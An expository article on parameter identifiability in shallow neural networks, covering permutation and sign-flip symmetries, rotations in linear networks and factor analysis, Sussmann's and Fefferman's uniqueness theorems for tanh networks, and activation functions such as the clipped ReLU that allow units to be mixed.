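# Are the hidden units and weights of a shallow neural network uniquely determined by its function?

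## What it means for a network's function to determine its hidden units

A shallow neural network, which has one hidden layer, adds up the outputs of many hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through the same fixed curve. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network's output fits some data. Someone who uses the network sees its inputs and outputs, but not its weights or the values of its hidden units. How much could that person work out about the weights and units from the network's output on every possible input? If two networks give the same output on every input, must they have the same weights and units?

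A shallow network's function never fully determines its hidden units, because reordering them leaves the function unchanged. For many common activation functions, reordering and one or two similarly mild changes are the only ones that preserve the network's output, provided that no unit is redundant. For other activation functions, one can mix the units with each other without changing the output. Mathematicians have worked on the problem since about 1990. It also matters to researchers who try to explain what individual units in trained networks respond to, because such an explanation is worth less if quite different units could produce the same function.

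### The network and its parameters

A shallow network with m hidden units computes

f(x) = c + Σ a_i σ(w_i·x + b_i),

where the sum runs over i = 1, …, m and x is a list of d numbers. The vector w_i holds the incoming weights of unit i, one for each input. The hidden bias b_i shifts the unit's threshold, the outgoing weight a_i sets how much the unit contributes to the output, and the output bias c moves the whole function up or down. With d inputs and one output that makes (d + 2)m + 1 parameters, so a network with 10 inputs and 20 units has 241. If there are several outputs, each a_i and c become vectors.

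The fixed curve σ is the activation function. The usual choices are the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1; tanh, which has the same S shape but runs from −1 to 1; and the ReLU, max{0, z}, which is zero for negative z and equal to z otherwise. If each input is either 0 or 1, a ReLU unit with incoming weights (1, 1) and bias −1.5 has a positive output only when both inputs are 1. With a bias of −0.5, its output is positive when at least one input is 1. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, require only that σ be non-affine, meaning that its graph is not a straight line. A straight line is the worst case for determining the hidden units from the network's function.

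### Equivalence, symmetry and identifiability

*Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (Shen, 2023) defines two parameter settings as functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. A symmetry is a change to the parameters that leaves the function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), connects the two ideas through the fibre of a function, which is the set of all parameter settings that compute it. The parameters are identifiable up to a given list of symmetries if those symmetries can turn any setting in a fibre into any other setting in that fibre.

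Whether a network's function determines its hidden units depends on which networks one compares. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the function. Uniqueness theorems therefore tend to cover only irreducible networks. A network is irreducible if no network of the same kind with fewer hidden units computes the same function.

The claim depends on the inputs too. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, study ReLU networks that receive only nonnegative inputs, as a layer does when it sits on top of another ReLU layer. There, a unit with nonnegative weights and bias never switches off, so it behaves like a straight line. Compare

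ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) and ½ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + ½ReLU(x₂).

The two networks agree whenever x₁ and x₂ are both nonnegative, although no reordering or rescaling of units turns one into the other. At the input (−1, 1), however, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs ½. Whether they compute the same function therefore depends on the domain.

Many theorems also hold only for generic parameters, meaning all settings outside a set of measure zero. A random draw from a continuous distribution avoids such a set with probability one. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU unit that computes ReLU(ax + b) for one number x. If a is not zero, the slope of the graph and the point where it bends determine a and b exactly. But (a, b) = (0, 0) and (0, −1) both compute the constant zero, and positive rescaling cannot turn one into the other. The exceptions form the half-line a = 0, b ≤ 0, which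 has no area in the plane of all settings. Gegenfurtner and colleagues instead describe their generic parameters as an open and dense set; both descriptions apply when the exceptions are defined by polynomial equations. Under either description, training can still produce an exception, because it is not a random draw from the parameter space. For example, a training penalty can drive weights to exactly zero.

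### Reordering

Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, only reorders the terms of the sum, so the network's function stays the same. In matrix form, a permutation matrix P rearranges the rows of incoming weights and the hidden biases, and its inverse rearranges the outgoing weights to match. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) traces this to the identity Pσ(z) = σ(Pz). Permuting before or after applying σ gives the same result because σ acts on each unit separately. The identity holds for every activation function, so choosing a different one cannot rule out reordering.

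A network with m units that all differ therefore has m! equivalent versions, counting itself. For 20 units that is about 2.4 × 10^18. A convention for ordering the units removes this freedom. Shen lists them by decreasing hidden bias, which leaves one representative of each set of reorderings (ties aside) and cuts the volume of the parameter space by a factor of m!. Reordering changes the units' labels but not the patterns each unit responds to.

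Other identities of this kind produce other symmetries. For a ReLU, σ(αz) = ασ(z) for any positive α, so doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight leaves the network's function unchanged. The unit's values double, but it is active on the same inputs. For tanh, one can instead flip the signs of the incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight. Someone interpreting the network can tolerate these symmetries because each unit keeps its identity, but a symmetry that combined different units would seriously undermine the interpretation.

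### The rotation problem

Linear networks have such a symmetry. Without biases and with σ(z) = z, the input X produces hidden values Z = UX and output Y = VZ. For any invertible matrix R, replacing U by RU and V by VR⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because VR⁻¹RUX = VUX, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023). Zhao and colleagues show that the symmetry remains when the network has hidden biases, provided they are also multiplied by R.

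With two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and with semicolons separating the rows of each matrix, let

U = [1 0; 0 1], V = [3 1; 1 3], R = [1 −1; 1 1].

The first hidden unit simply copies x₁ and the second copies x₂. The outputs are 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂. Since R⁻¹ = ½[1 1; −1 1], the equivalent pair is

RU = [1 −1; 1 1], VR⁻¹ = [1 2; −1 2].

Here the first unit computes x₁ − x₂ and the second x₁ + x₂. Both networks can be followed on three inputs:

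| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden values, original | Hidden values, mixed | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (4, 4) |

The first unit in the original network could fairly be called an x₁ detector, but no unit in the mixed network could, even though both networks give the same output for every input. Nearly any other choice of R would also preserve the function. With m hidden units, R has m² entries, so the equivalent weight settings form a continuous family with m² dimensions rather than a finite set.

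This freedom allows nearly any change to the hidden layer, according to Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) in *Not all solutions are created equal*. They derived all the optimal weights of linear networks with one hidden layer and illustrated the result with a task in which the network learns where items sit in a hierarchy. They chose weights that solve the task perfectly and make the items' hidden values, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

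In the example above, a preference for small weights favors the mixed network over the original, because the squared weights add up to 14 in the mixed network and 22 in the original. The smallest total any equivalent pair can reach is 12, and even reaching that minimum does not determine the hidden units. Braun and colleagues prove that minimum-norm solutions remain free up to an orthogonal transformation, which is a rotation or reflection of the hidden space. These transformations preserve lengths and angles, so the minimum does fix how similar any two inputs look to the hidden layer as a whole. An analyst of a minimum-norm network can therefore measure something definite by comparing whole patterns of hidden activity, but not by examining what a single unit does.

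### The same trouble in factor analysis

Statisticians met this problem before neural networks were common. Factor analysis explains many correlated measurements by a few unobserved quantities, called factors. Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904, when he attributed schoolchildren's grades to a single factor of general intelligence. Shalizi's textbook chapter *Factor Models* (2016) writes the model as X = Fw + ε, where X contains the measurements, F each person's scores on the factors, w the loadings, and ε the noise. If there is more than one factor, we can rotate the factors by inserting an orthogonal matrix o and its transpose, whose product is the identity, to get X = (Fo)(oᵀw) + ε. This changes the scores and loadings but not the predicted data, so Shalizi asks how we can interpret the factors.

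Psychologists interpreted the factors anyway. *Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2023) gives the example of an exam with many questions, which the analyst reduces to two dimensions. A standard procedure called Varimax then rotates the axes, and perhaps the language questions fall along one and the mathematics questions along the other. Critics objected that the choice of axes was arbitrary. Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 that the critics were right for factors with a normal (Gaussian) distribution, because independent normal variables of equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle.

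Rohe and Zeng answer that the normal distribution is the exception. By a theorem of Maxwell's, it is the only distribution of independent variables that looks the same after any rotation. For instance, two independent variables spread evenly over an interval fill a square, and its sides show where the axes lie. The order of the k axes and the sign of each remain undetermined, which leaves k!·2^k possibilities. A related theorem in independent component analysis, a method for recovering mixed signals, identifies the components up to reordering and rescaling. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that this theorem fails with as few as two Gaussian components.

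In his notes *Factor Models in Statistics* (2015, since revised), Shalizi grants that if most samples lie along a few preferred axes, it is reasonable to use those axes. But he says that someone who chose other axes would not be wrong and would only find the distribution more complicated to describe. He agrees with Rohe and Zeng about the mathematics but disagrees about how much one can conclude from the existence of preferred axes.

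### What a nonlinearity might change

In factor analysis, ruling out rotations requires an assumption about quantities nobody observes. A neural network offers a firmer basis for ruling out mixtures of its hidden units, because the activation function is known and acts on each unit separately. If we add a ReLU to the worked example, the mixing that left the linear network's function unchanged now changes it. The original network still maps the input (0, 1) to the output (1, 3), but in the mixed network the ReLU turns the hidden values −1 and 1 into 0 and 1, so the output is (2, 2).

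This fits the pattern that *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes, in which the symmetries depend on the activation. A linear activation allows any invertible matrix, one like the ReLU allows each unit to be rescaled separately, and every activation allows permutations. But a failed mixture rules out only one R, and some quite different set of weights might still compute the same function. We can check that a symmetry works with a line of algebra, but showing that there are no others requires a theorem that covers every competing network.

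Whether a network's function determines its hidden units matters for interpretation. If units can be mixed freely without changing the function, "unit 37 detects faces" describes one choice of coordinates for the hidden layer, and, as Shalizi argues, an equivalent network may have no such unit. This raises two questions. The first is when a nonlinearity rules out such mixing. The second is whether a unit that is uniquely determined by the function must also be a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents and that an interpreter would want to name.

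## Tanh networks: unique up to order and sign

In 1992, the mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved that if a shallow tanh network has no redundant units, the only other such networks with the same function are those obtained by reordering its units and flipping their signs.

Tanh is an odd function, meaning tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Negating a unit's incoming weights and bias therefore flips the sign of its output on every input. If we also negate its outgoing weight, the two sign changes cancel and the unit's contribution a·tanh(w·x + b) stays the same.

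Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, sets out the exact statement. A tanh network is irreducible if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Every outgoing weight a_i is nonzero.
- Every incoming weight vector w_i is nonzero.
- No two units have (w_i, b_i) = (w_j, b_j) or (w_i, b_i) = −(w_j, b_j).

Two irreducible tanh networks compute the same function if and only if reorderings and sign flips can turn one into the other. They therefore have the same number of hidden units and the same output bias. With several outputs, a_i is a vector and needs only one nonzero entry.

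### How a redundant unit drops out

If a network breaks one of the conditions, a smaller network computes the same function. A unit with a_i = 0 adds nothing to the output, so we can delete it. A unit with w_i = 0 adds the constant a_i·tanh(b_i) for every input, so we can delete it and add that constant to the output bias. For example, 4tanh(0·x + 1) is about 3.05 for every x.

If two units have the same incoming weights and bias, we add their outgoing weights:

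2tanh(3x + 1) + 5tanh(3x + 1) = 7tanh(3x + 1).

If the incoming weights and biases are exactly opposite, we subtract instead:

2tanh(3x + 1) + 5tanh(−3x − 1) = −3tanh(3x + 1).

Merging two units can create a new redundancy. In 2tanh(3x + 1) + 2tanh(−3x − 1), the merged unit has an outgoing weight of zero, so it can be removed too. Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that repeats these steps until every remaining unit meets the conditions.

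According to *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* (Xia and Xu, 2025), Sussmann stated the condition on pairs differently, requiring that no two units have the same absolute value on every input. The two conditions are equivalent because tanh is odd and strictly increasing, so two units can have equal absolute values everywhere only if their weights and biases agree up to sign.

The theorem has to exclude redundant networks because their equivalent settings form continuous families. In the first merger above, the outgoing weights could be any pair that adds up to 7, such as 2 and 5 or 3 and 4. But only an exact coincidence makes a unit redundant. A network with the units tanh(3x + 1) and tanh(3.001x + 1) is irreducible as long as both outgoing weights are nonzero, even though the two units are almost identical on ordinary inputs.

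### Eight copies of a two-unit network

There are m! ways to order m units, and each unit has two possible signs, so an irreducible network has 2^m·m! equivalent versions, counting itself. These are all different parameter settings, because no unit's incoming weights and bias equal those of another unit or their own negatives. A network with two units has 8 versions, and one with ten units has 3,715,891,200.

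The network f(x) = 2tanh(3x + 1) − tanh(x − 2) has these eight versions:

| Version | First unit's contribution | Second unit's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2tanh(3x + 1) | −tanh(x − 2) |
| 2 | −2tanh(−3x − 1) | −tanh(x − 2) |
| 3 | 2tanh(3x + 1) | tanh(−x + 2) |
| 4 | −2tanh(−3x − 1) | tanh(−x + 2) |
| 5 | −tanh(x − 2) | 2tanh(3x + 1) |
| 6 | −tanh(x − 2) | −2tanh(−3x − 1) |
| 7 | tanh(−x + 2) | 2tanh(3x + 1) |
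| 8 | tanh(−x + 2) | −2tanh(−3x − 1) |

At x = 0 every version outputs 2tanh(1) + tanh(2), or about 2.487. By the theorem, no other tanh network with one or two hidden units computes f.

A convention can select one version from the list. Farrugia-Roberts describes a 1997 rule by Rüger and Ossen that flips each unit with a negative bias and then sorts the units by increasing bias, which selects version 3. Farrugia-Roberts's own rule makes the incoming weights positive and puts the largest first, which selects version 1. With either rule, we can test whether two irreducible networks compute the same function by converting both and comparing their parameters. The exception is networks that have units with zero bias, which the 1997 rule leaves ambiguous.

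The same contribution to the output can be described in two ways, depending on the convention. In version 1, the unit tanh(x − 2) rises with x and lowers the output. In version 3, the corresponding unit falls with x and raises the output.

The number of versions may also matter for training. According to Shalizi's *Symmetries of Neural Networks*, researchers pointed out in the 1990s that a large network has an immense number of copies of its best weights. Shalizi thinks this can help explain why training from different starting points leads to networks that behave nearly alike.

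### Reducing the theorem to linear independence

The proof has to show that only reorderings and sign flips preserve the function. Take two tanh networks that meet the three conditions and compute the same function, and mark the parameters of one with a prime. Subtracting one from the other gives

(c − c′) + Σ a_i tanh(w_i·x + b_i) − Σ a′_j tanh(w′_j·x + b′_j) = 0 for every x.

We say two units match if their incoming weights and biases are equal or exactly opposite. A unit can match at most one unit in the other network, because if it matched two, those two would match each other and break the third condition. We merge each matching pair into a single term, with coefficient a_i − a′_j if the weights and biases are equal and a_i + a′_j if they are opposite. This leaves a constant and multiples of tanh units, no two of which match.

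Suppose we knew that such units, together with the constant function 1, were linearly independent. This means that a weighted sum of them can be zero on every input only if all the coefficients are zero. The theorem then follows:

1. The constant term is zero, so c = c′.
2. An unmatched unit would still have its own outgoing weight as its coefficient, which is nonzero. So there are no unmatched units, and the networks have equally many units.
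3. The coefficients of the merged pairs are zero, so a_i = a′_j where the incoming weights and biases are equal and a_i = −a′_j where they are opposite.

The networks therefore differ only by reordering and sign flips. With several outputs, we can apply the argument to each output in turn.

The same reasoning shows that any network meeting the three conditions is irreducible. Suppose a smaller network computed the same function. We could remove any redundant units from it until it met the conditions too. But then the two networks would have the same number of units, which is a contradiction.

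### Choosing a line

We can reduce the problem to a single input by restricting x to a line, x = tv, where v is a fixed direction and t is a number. Unit i becomes tanh(α_i t + β_i), where α_i = w_i·v and β_i = b_i. If a weighted sum of units is zero for every x, it is also zero along the line.

Different units must remain different functions when restricted to the line. For example, tanh(x₁) and tanh(x₂) both become tanh(t) along v = (1, 1), but they become tanh(t) and tanh(2t) along v = (1, 2).

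Almost every direction v works. A direction fails only if it makes some α_i zero, or makes α_i = ±α_j for two units whose weight vectors are not already equal or opposite. Each of these conditions restricts v to a hyperplane through the origin, and finitely many hyperplanes cannot fill the space. If two units have equal or opposite weight vectors, their biases distinguish them.

Xia and Xu make this choice from a list of directions, any d of which span the d-dimensional input space. For each pair of distinct vectors, at most d − 1 directions on the list fail to separate the two. A list of (d − 1)·M(M − 1)/2 + 1 directions therefore contains at least one that separates all M distinct vectors. With two units and two inputs, the five vectors to separate are w₁, w₂, −w₁, −w₂ and 0, so 11 directions are enough.

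### Comparing poles

We still have to show that if

C + Σ c_i tanh(α_i t + β_i) = 0 for every real t,

then C and all the c_i are zero. We can flip signs so that every α_i is positive, which only changes the signs of some coefficients. No two of the pairs (α_i, β_i) are then equal.

The next step is to let t be a complex number. For real z, tanh(z) stays between −1 and 1. But tanh(z) = sinh(z)/cosh(z), and cosh(z) is zero at z = iπ(k + ½) for every whole number k. At these points, which are called poles, tanh becomes infinite. The poles of tanh(αt + β) are therefore at

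t = −β/α + iπ(k + ½)/α.

The poles form a vertical column of evenly spaced points in the complex plane. The column crosses the real axis at −β/α, and the nearest poles lie π/(2α) above and below the axis, so they are closer to it when α is larger.

By the identity theorem of complex analysis, if the weighted sum is zero on the real line, it is zero everywhere away from the poles. It therefore cannot become infinite anywhere. (The real-variable version of this theorem also implies that if two tanh networks agree on any open region of inputs, they agree everywhere. This was not true of the ReLU networks that agreed only on nonnegative inputs.)

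Now take a unit with the largest α and its nearest pole above the real axis. Units with a smaller α have no poles this close to the axis. Another unit with the same α has poles at the same height, but in a different column because its β is different. Only one term therefore becomes infinite at the chosen pole, and nothing can cancel it, so its coefficient must be zero. We can remove that unit and repeat the argument with the largest remaining α until only the constant C is left, which must also be zero. This completes the proof.

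We start with the largest α because the poles of a term with a smaller α can all cancel. In 3tanh(3t) − tanh(t), for example, every pole of tanh(t), at heights π/2, 3π/2 and so on, is also a pole of tanh(3t). Near a pole p, the term c·tanh(αt + β) behaves like (c/α)/(t − p), and c/α is called its residue. Here the residues are 1 and −1, so the sum has no pole at any of these points. The pole of tanh(3t) at height π/6 remains, because tanh(t) has no pole there.

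For the earlier example, f(x) = 2tanh(3x + 1) − tanh(x − 2), the poles are as follows:

| Unit's contribution | Real part of poles | Nearest height | Spacing | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2tanh(3x + 1) | −1/3 | π/6 ≈ 0.52 | π/3 ≈ 1.05 | 2/3 |
| −tanh(x − 2) | 2 | π/2 ≈ 1.57 | π ≈ 3.14 | −1 |

We can recover the parameters from this table. The spacing gives the size of the incoming weight but not its sign. Once we choose a sign, the real part gives the bias and the residue gives the outgoing weight. The opposite choice reverses the signs of all three, which is a sign flip. The output bias is the average of the limits of f as x goes to plus and minus infinity, which are 1 and −1, so c = 0. This proof of uniqueness is not a practical method for recovering the weights, because someone who can only observe outputs at real inputs cannot look up the poles directly.

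### Sussmann's proof and a proof with real numbers

Sussmann also used linear independence, which Xia and Xu cite as the first lemma in his paper. The argument from poles seems closer to another proof from the same period, by Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag. In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (1993), Fefferman and Markel credit both Sussmann and Sontag with sharp uniqueness theorems for one hidden layer, but mention complex variables only in connection with Sontag's proof.

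Xia and Xu offer an alternative to Sussmann's proof of the lemma that needs only real numbers. They write it for the sigmoid, which is a shifted and rescaled tanh. For tanh itself, the argument starts from the fact that when α is positive and t is large,

tanh(αt + β) = 1 − 2e^(−2(αt + β)) + 2e^(−4(αt + β)) − ….

If a weighted sum of units is zero, the total coefficient of each exponential in t must be zero. This time we start with the smallest α, which we call α₀. However, different units can produce the same exponential. For example, units with α = 1 and α = 3 both produce a term in e^(−6t).

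Prime numbers solve this problem. A unit with a larger α_j can produce the exponential e^(−2qα₀t), where q is prime, only if qα₀ = kα_j for some whole number k, which means that α₀/α_j = k/q. Since k is smaller than q and q is prime, k/q is in lowest terms, so each larger α_j can produce this exponential for at most one prime q. In the example, only the prime 3 causes a collision.

For any other prime q, only the units with α = α₀ contribute to this exponential, so their coefficients satisfy

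Σ c_i e^(−2qβ_i) = 0.

If there is one such unit, its coefficient must be zero. If there are r of them, their biases are all different, and r suitable primes give r equations whose only solution is zero. We can then remove these units and continue with the next smallest α.

*Linear Independence of Generalized Neurons and Related Functions* (2024) fully characterizes this kind of linear independence for several classes of activation functions, including tanh and the sigmoid.

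### Earlier work and deeper networks

Robert Hecht-Nielsen had raised the uniqueness problem by 1990, when he published a paper on the algebraic structure of weight spaces. In 1993 An Mei Chen, Haw-minn Lu and Hecht-Nielsen studied a related question about tanh networks with any number of layers: which transformations of the whole parameter space leave every network's function unchanged? According to Farrugia-Roberts, they showed that exchanging units and flipping signs generate all such transformations that are analytic, a strong form of smoothness.

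Without that restriction, other transformations also preserve every network's function. One example flips a unit only when its outgoing weight is above 5 or below −5, so it changes abruptly at those values. The restriction also excludes transformations that act only on redundant networks. A result about transformations of the whole space does not by itself rule out that two particular networks compute the same function for some other reason. Sussmann's theorem does rule this out for irreducible networks with one hidden layer.

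Charles Fefferman extended uniqueness to deep tanh networks. He and Scott Markel outlined the proof in 1993, and he published it in full in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994). Under his conditions, the function determines the number of layers, the number of units in each layer and all the weights and biases, up to reordering and sign flips within the hidden layers. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, state the conditions as follows:

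- Every bias is nonzero, and no two biases in the same layer have the same absolute value.
- Every weight is nonzero, so each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below.
- If two units in a layer of D units receive input from the same unit below, the ratio of those two weights is not a fraction p/q with q between 1 and 100D².

Fefferman's proof also uses poles. The poles of units in the first hidden layer form evenly spaced columns, as before. Near one of these poles, a unit in the second layer applies tanh to a quantity that grows without limit and passes through infinitely many poles of tanh. The second-layer unit therefore has infinitely many poles crowded around each first-layer pole. The same thing happens at each later layer.

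This makes it possible to separate the layers. We take all the points where the output function breaks down, keep only those with infinitely many others arbitrarily close to them, and repeat. Leaving technicalities aside, the number of rounds until no points remain is the number of layers, counting the output layer, which also applies tanh in Fefferman's networks. The last points to be removed are the columns from the first hidden layer, which give its weights and biases up to sign. Fefferman then works up through the later layers to find the rest.

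The condition on ratios is there because evenly spaced sets of points can be hard to separate. Fefferman and Markel give the example of the odd and even integers. Together they make up all the integers, so you cannot tell from the combined set alone whether it came from one sequence or two. Poles can also cancel, as in 3tanh(3t) − tanh(t), and Fefferman had to adjust his proof to allow for this.

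Sussmann's theorem requires only irreducibility, which is a much weaker condition than Fefferman's. For example, the network 3tanh(3t) − tanh(t) does not meet Fefferman's conditions, because both hidden units have zero bias and their incoming weights are in the ratio 3 to 1. But it is irreducible, so Sussmann's theorem still applies.

Fefferman's conditions exclude only a set of measure zero, but Vlačić and Bölcskei object that practitioners would hardly consider the remaining networks typical. Real networks often have biases of exactly zero or lack some connections. They also point out that Fefferman derived the conditions from what his proof required. Fefferman and Markel had themselves suggested looking for minimal conditions. Vlačić and Bölcskei show that, for any activation function, uniqueness requires at least excluding layers in which two units have identical incoming weights and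 biases. They construct activation functions arbitrarily close to tanh for which excluding these layers is enough, but tanh itself is not one of them. Farrugia-Roberts credits their later papers with generalizing Sussmann's results to a very broad class of architectures and activation functions.

### Why these symmetries never mix units

Reordering the hidden units and flipping their signs multiplies the vector of their values by a matrix with exactly one nonzero entry, either 1 or −1, in each row and each column. Each new unit is therefore one of the old units or its negative. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so no sequence of reorderings and flips can combine two units.

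With two units, these eight matrices are the rotations and reflections that map a square onto itself. A rotation by 90° turns the hidden values (h₁, h₂) into (−h₂, h₁), which only swaps the units and flips the sign of one. A rotation by 45° would make the first unit (h₁ − h₂)/√2, a mixture of the two. A linear network allows this rotation and infinitely many others, but an irreducible tanh network does not. Rohe and Zeng found the same count, 2^m·m!, for factors that are not normally distributed.

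Linear independence also shows why a single tanh unit can't equal a mixture of two units from an irreducible network. Suppose h₁ and h₂ belong to such a network and another tanh unit h′ equals r₁h₁ + r₂h₂, where r₁ and r₂ are both nonzero. Then h′ − r₁h₁ − r₂h₂ is zero on every input. If h′ matches neither h₁ nor h₂, this contradicts linear independence, whether h′ has nonzero incoming weights or is constant because they are all zero. If h′ matches h₁, we can merge those two terms, but h₂ still has a nonzero coefficient, which is again a contradiction. The same argument applies if h′ matches h₂.

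If a unit is close to 1 for pictures of dogs and close to −1 for other pictures, flipping its sign reverses these values. The flipped unit still separates the same pictures and is zero on the same hyperplane w·x + b = 0, so an interpreter should not attach any meaning to which side is positive.

Each hidden unit in an irreducible shallow tanh network has a counterpart in every equivalent network with the same number of tanh units. The counterpart's output either equals the original unit's output on every input or is its exact negative on every input. Shalizi's worry that an equivalent network may have no counterpart to unit 37 therefore does not apply to these networks.

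## Which activation functions allow units to be mixed

The uniqueness proof for tanh networks relied on shifted and rescaled copies of tanh being linearly independent. The rest of the proof, such as the choice of a line, also works for other activation functions. So the question for any activation function σ is whether its copies are linearly independent.

Albertini and Sontag, in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, give an exact definition. Take any nonzero numbers ω₁, …, ω_n and any numbers θ₁, …, θ_n such that no two of the pairs (ω_i, θ_i) are equal or exactly opposite. If the functions

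1, σ(ω₁t + θ₁), …, σ(ω_n t + θ_n)

are linearly independent for every such choice, σ has the independence property. In 1993 Albertini, Sontag and Maillot used this property to settle the uniqueness problem for shallow networks.

The definition leaves out opposite pairs because they are dependent whenever σ is odd or even. If σ is odd, we can negate a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight, as we did for tanh. If σ is even, like e^(−t²), we can negate only the incoming weights and bias. If σ is neither, we have to check opposite pairs separately.

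### When copies of a function add up to a constant

As with tanh, subtracting one network from another that computes the same function gives an equation, which for a single input has the form

Σ λ_p σ(ω_p t + θ_p) = ζ for every t,

where ζ is a constant. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, call such an equation an affine symmetry of σ if it is minimal, meaning that no smaller set of the same copies is linearly dependent, even together with the constant function. For example, tanh(t) + tanh(−t) = 0 is the affine symmetry behind sign flips. The left side is itself a network with two units that outputs zero for every input, and we can add it to any other tanh network without changing the function. (The ReLU and its smooth relatives softplus, GELU and SiLU satisfy σ(t) − σ(−t) = t, which falls outside the definition because the right side is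 a straight line instead of a constant.)

The clipped ReLU, ρ(t) = min{1, max{0, t}}, has a more troublesome symmetry. Its graph is zero for negative t, climbs a straight ramp from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. As Vlačić and Bölcskei point out,

ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1).

The term ½ρ(2t) climbs the lower half of the ramp, while t goes from 0 to ½, and ½ρ(2t − 1) climbs the upper half. At t = ¾ they equal ½ and ¼, which add up to ¾. So one unit does the work of two, and we can split either half again to get equivalent networks with three units, four units and so on. The split doesn't have to be in the middle either. For any s between 0 and 1,

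ρ(t) = sρ(t/s) + (1 − s)ρ((t − s)/(1 − s)).

These larger networks all have units to spare, so they would not count against a theorem about irreducible networks. But uniqueness can fail for irreducible clipped ReLU networks too. Consider

3ρ(t/3) + ρ(t − 1) and 2ρ(t/2) + 2ρ((t − 1)/2).

In the network on the left, one ramp runs from t = 0 to 3 and the other from 1 to 2. On the right, the ramps run from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3. All four have slope 1. The sums are equal for every t. For example, at t = 2.5 the left side is 2.5 + 1 and the right side is 2 + 1.5. The function shows that one ramp stops at t = 2 and the other at t = 3, but not which of them starts at t = 0. A single unit can't compute this function, because the function's slope changes from 1 to 2 and back to 1.

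This ambiguity arises only because the ramps have slopes of equal size. If the slopes were 1 and 2, the slope of the function would fall by 2 where the steeper ramp stopped, so we could tell which ramp had ended. If m ramps have slopes that all differ in size and end points that are all different, the function has 2m bends, and a network that computes it with m units must use each bend as an end point exactly once. The two ends of a ramp change the slope by equal and opposite amounts, so we can pair them up. An irreducible clipped ReLU network with one input is therefore unique up to reordering and flips, except possibly when slopes match in size or end points coincide. For tanh networks, irreducibility alone guarantees this uniqueness.

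Vlačić and Bölcskei extend this approach to networks with many layers and arbitrary activation functions. They use affine symmetries to generate other networks with the same function. This method produces every equivalent network unless some network outputs zero everywhere and has no internal symmetries. They prove that no such network exists for a class of activation functions that includes tanh, which settles the problem Fefferman left open.

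### A criterion for bounded activation functions

In *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks*, Kůrková and Kainen (1994) characterized which bounded, non-constant and asymptotically constant activation functions (those that level off for large inputs) give uniqueness. Neruda restates their theorem in *Feed-forward Neural Networks and Minimal Search Space Learning*. The theorem covers networks in which every outgoing weight is nonzero and no two units have the same incoming weights and bias, with a further restriction on constant units. Equivalent networks of this kind differ only in the order of their units if and only if the activation function σ is neither self-affine nor affinely recursive.

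A self-affine function equals a multiple of one other shifted or rescaled copy of itself, possibly plus a constant. Tanh is self-affine because tanh(t) = −tanh(−t). An affinely recursive function, such as the clipped ReLU, equals a combination of several such copies. The theorem allows the networks to have different numbers of units, so splitting one ramp into two is enough to show that clipped ReLU networks are not uniquely determined by their function.

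Self-affinity gives a generalized version of the sign flip. In *Symmetries of Neural Networks*, Shalizi suspects that it allows something more like a rotation, although he adds that he needs to reread the paper. For continuous activation functions, it does not. Suppose σ(t) = aσ(vt + b) + c for every t, with σ continuous, bounded and asymptotically constant:

- If v is neither 1 nor −1, we can apply the equation repeatedly to move any t towards the point where vt + b = t. Continuity and boundedness then force σ to be constant.
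- If v = 1 and b is not zero, σ either repeats itself forever or grows without limit, unless it is constant.
- If v = −1, the graph has a mirror or half-turn symmetry about one point. This is an ordinary flip.

Flips never combine units, as we saw for tanh. If a mixture r₁h₁ + r₂h₂ of two different hidden units is itself a hidden unit, then three copies of σ satisfy a linear equation, which makes σ affinely recursive.

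It can be hard to prove that a function is not affinely recursive. Kůrková (1996), in *Trade-off Between the Size of Weights and the Number of Hidden Units*, says the proof requires a special property of the function that contradicts the equation. Singularities in the complex plane can be such a property, as the poles of tanh were. The Gaussian e^(−t²) has no poles, so she and her coauthor used its behavior for large t instead. Neruda lists the Gaussian and the logistic function as not affinely recursive.

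Apart from polynomials, Kůrková wrote, every affinely recursive function she and Kainen knew of was non-smooth. Her example was the Daubechies scaling function, which comes from wavelet theory. But the sine function is smooth and also meets her definition, since

sin(t + 1) + sin(t − 1) = 2cos(1)·sin(t).

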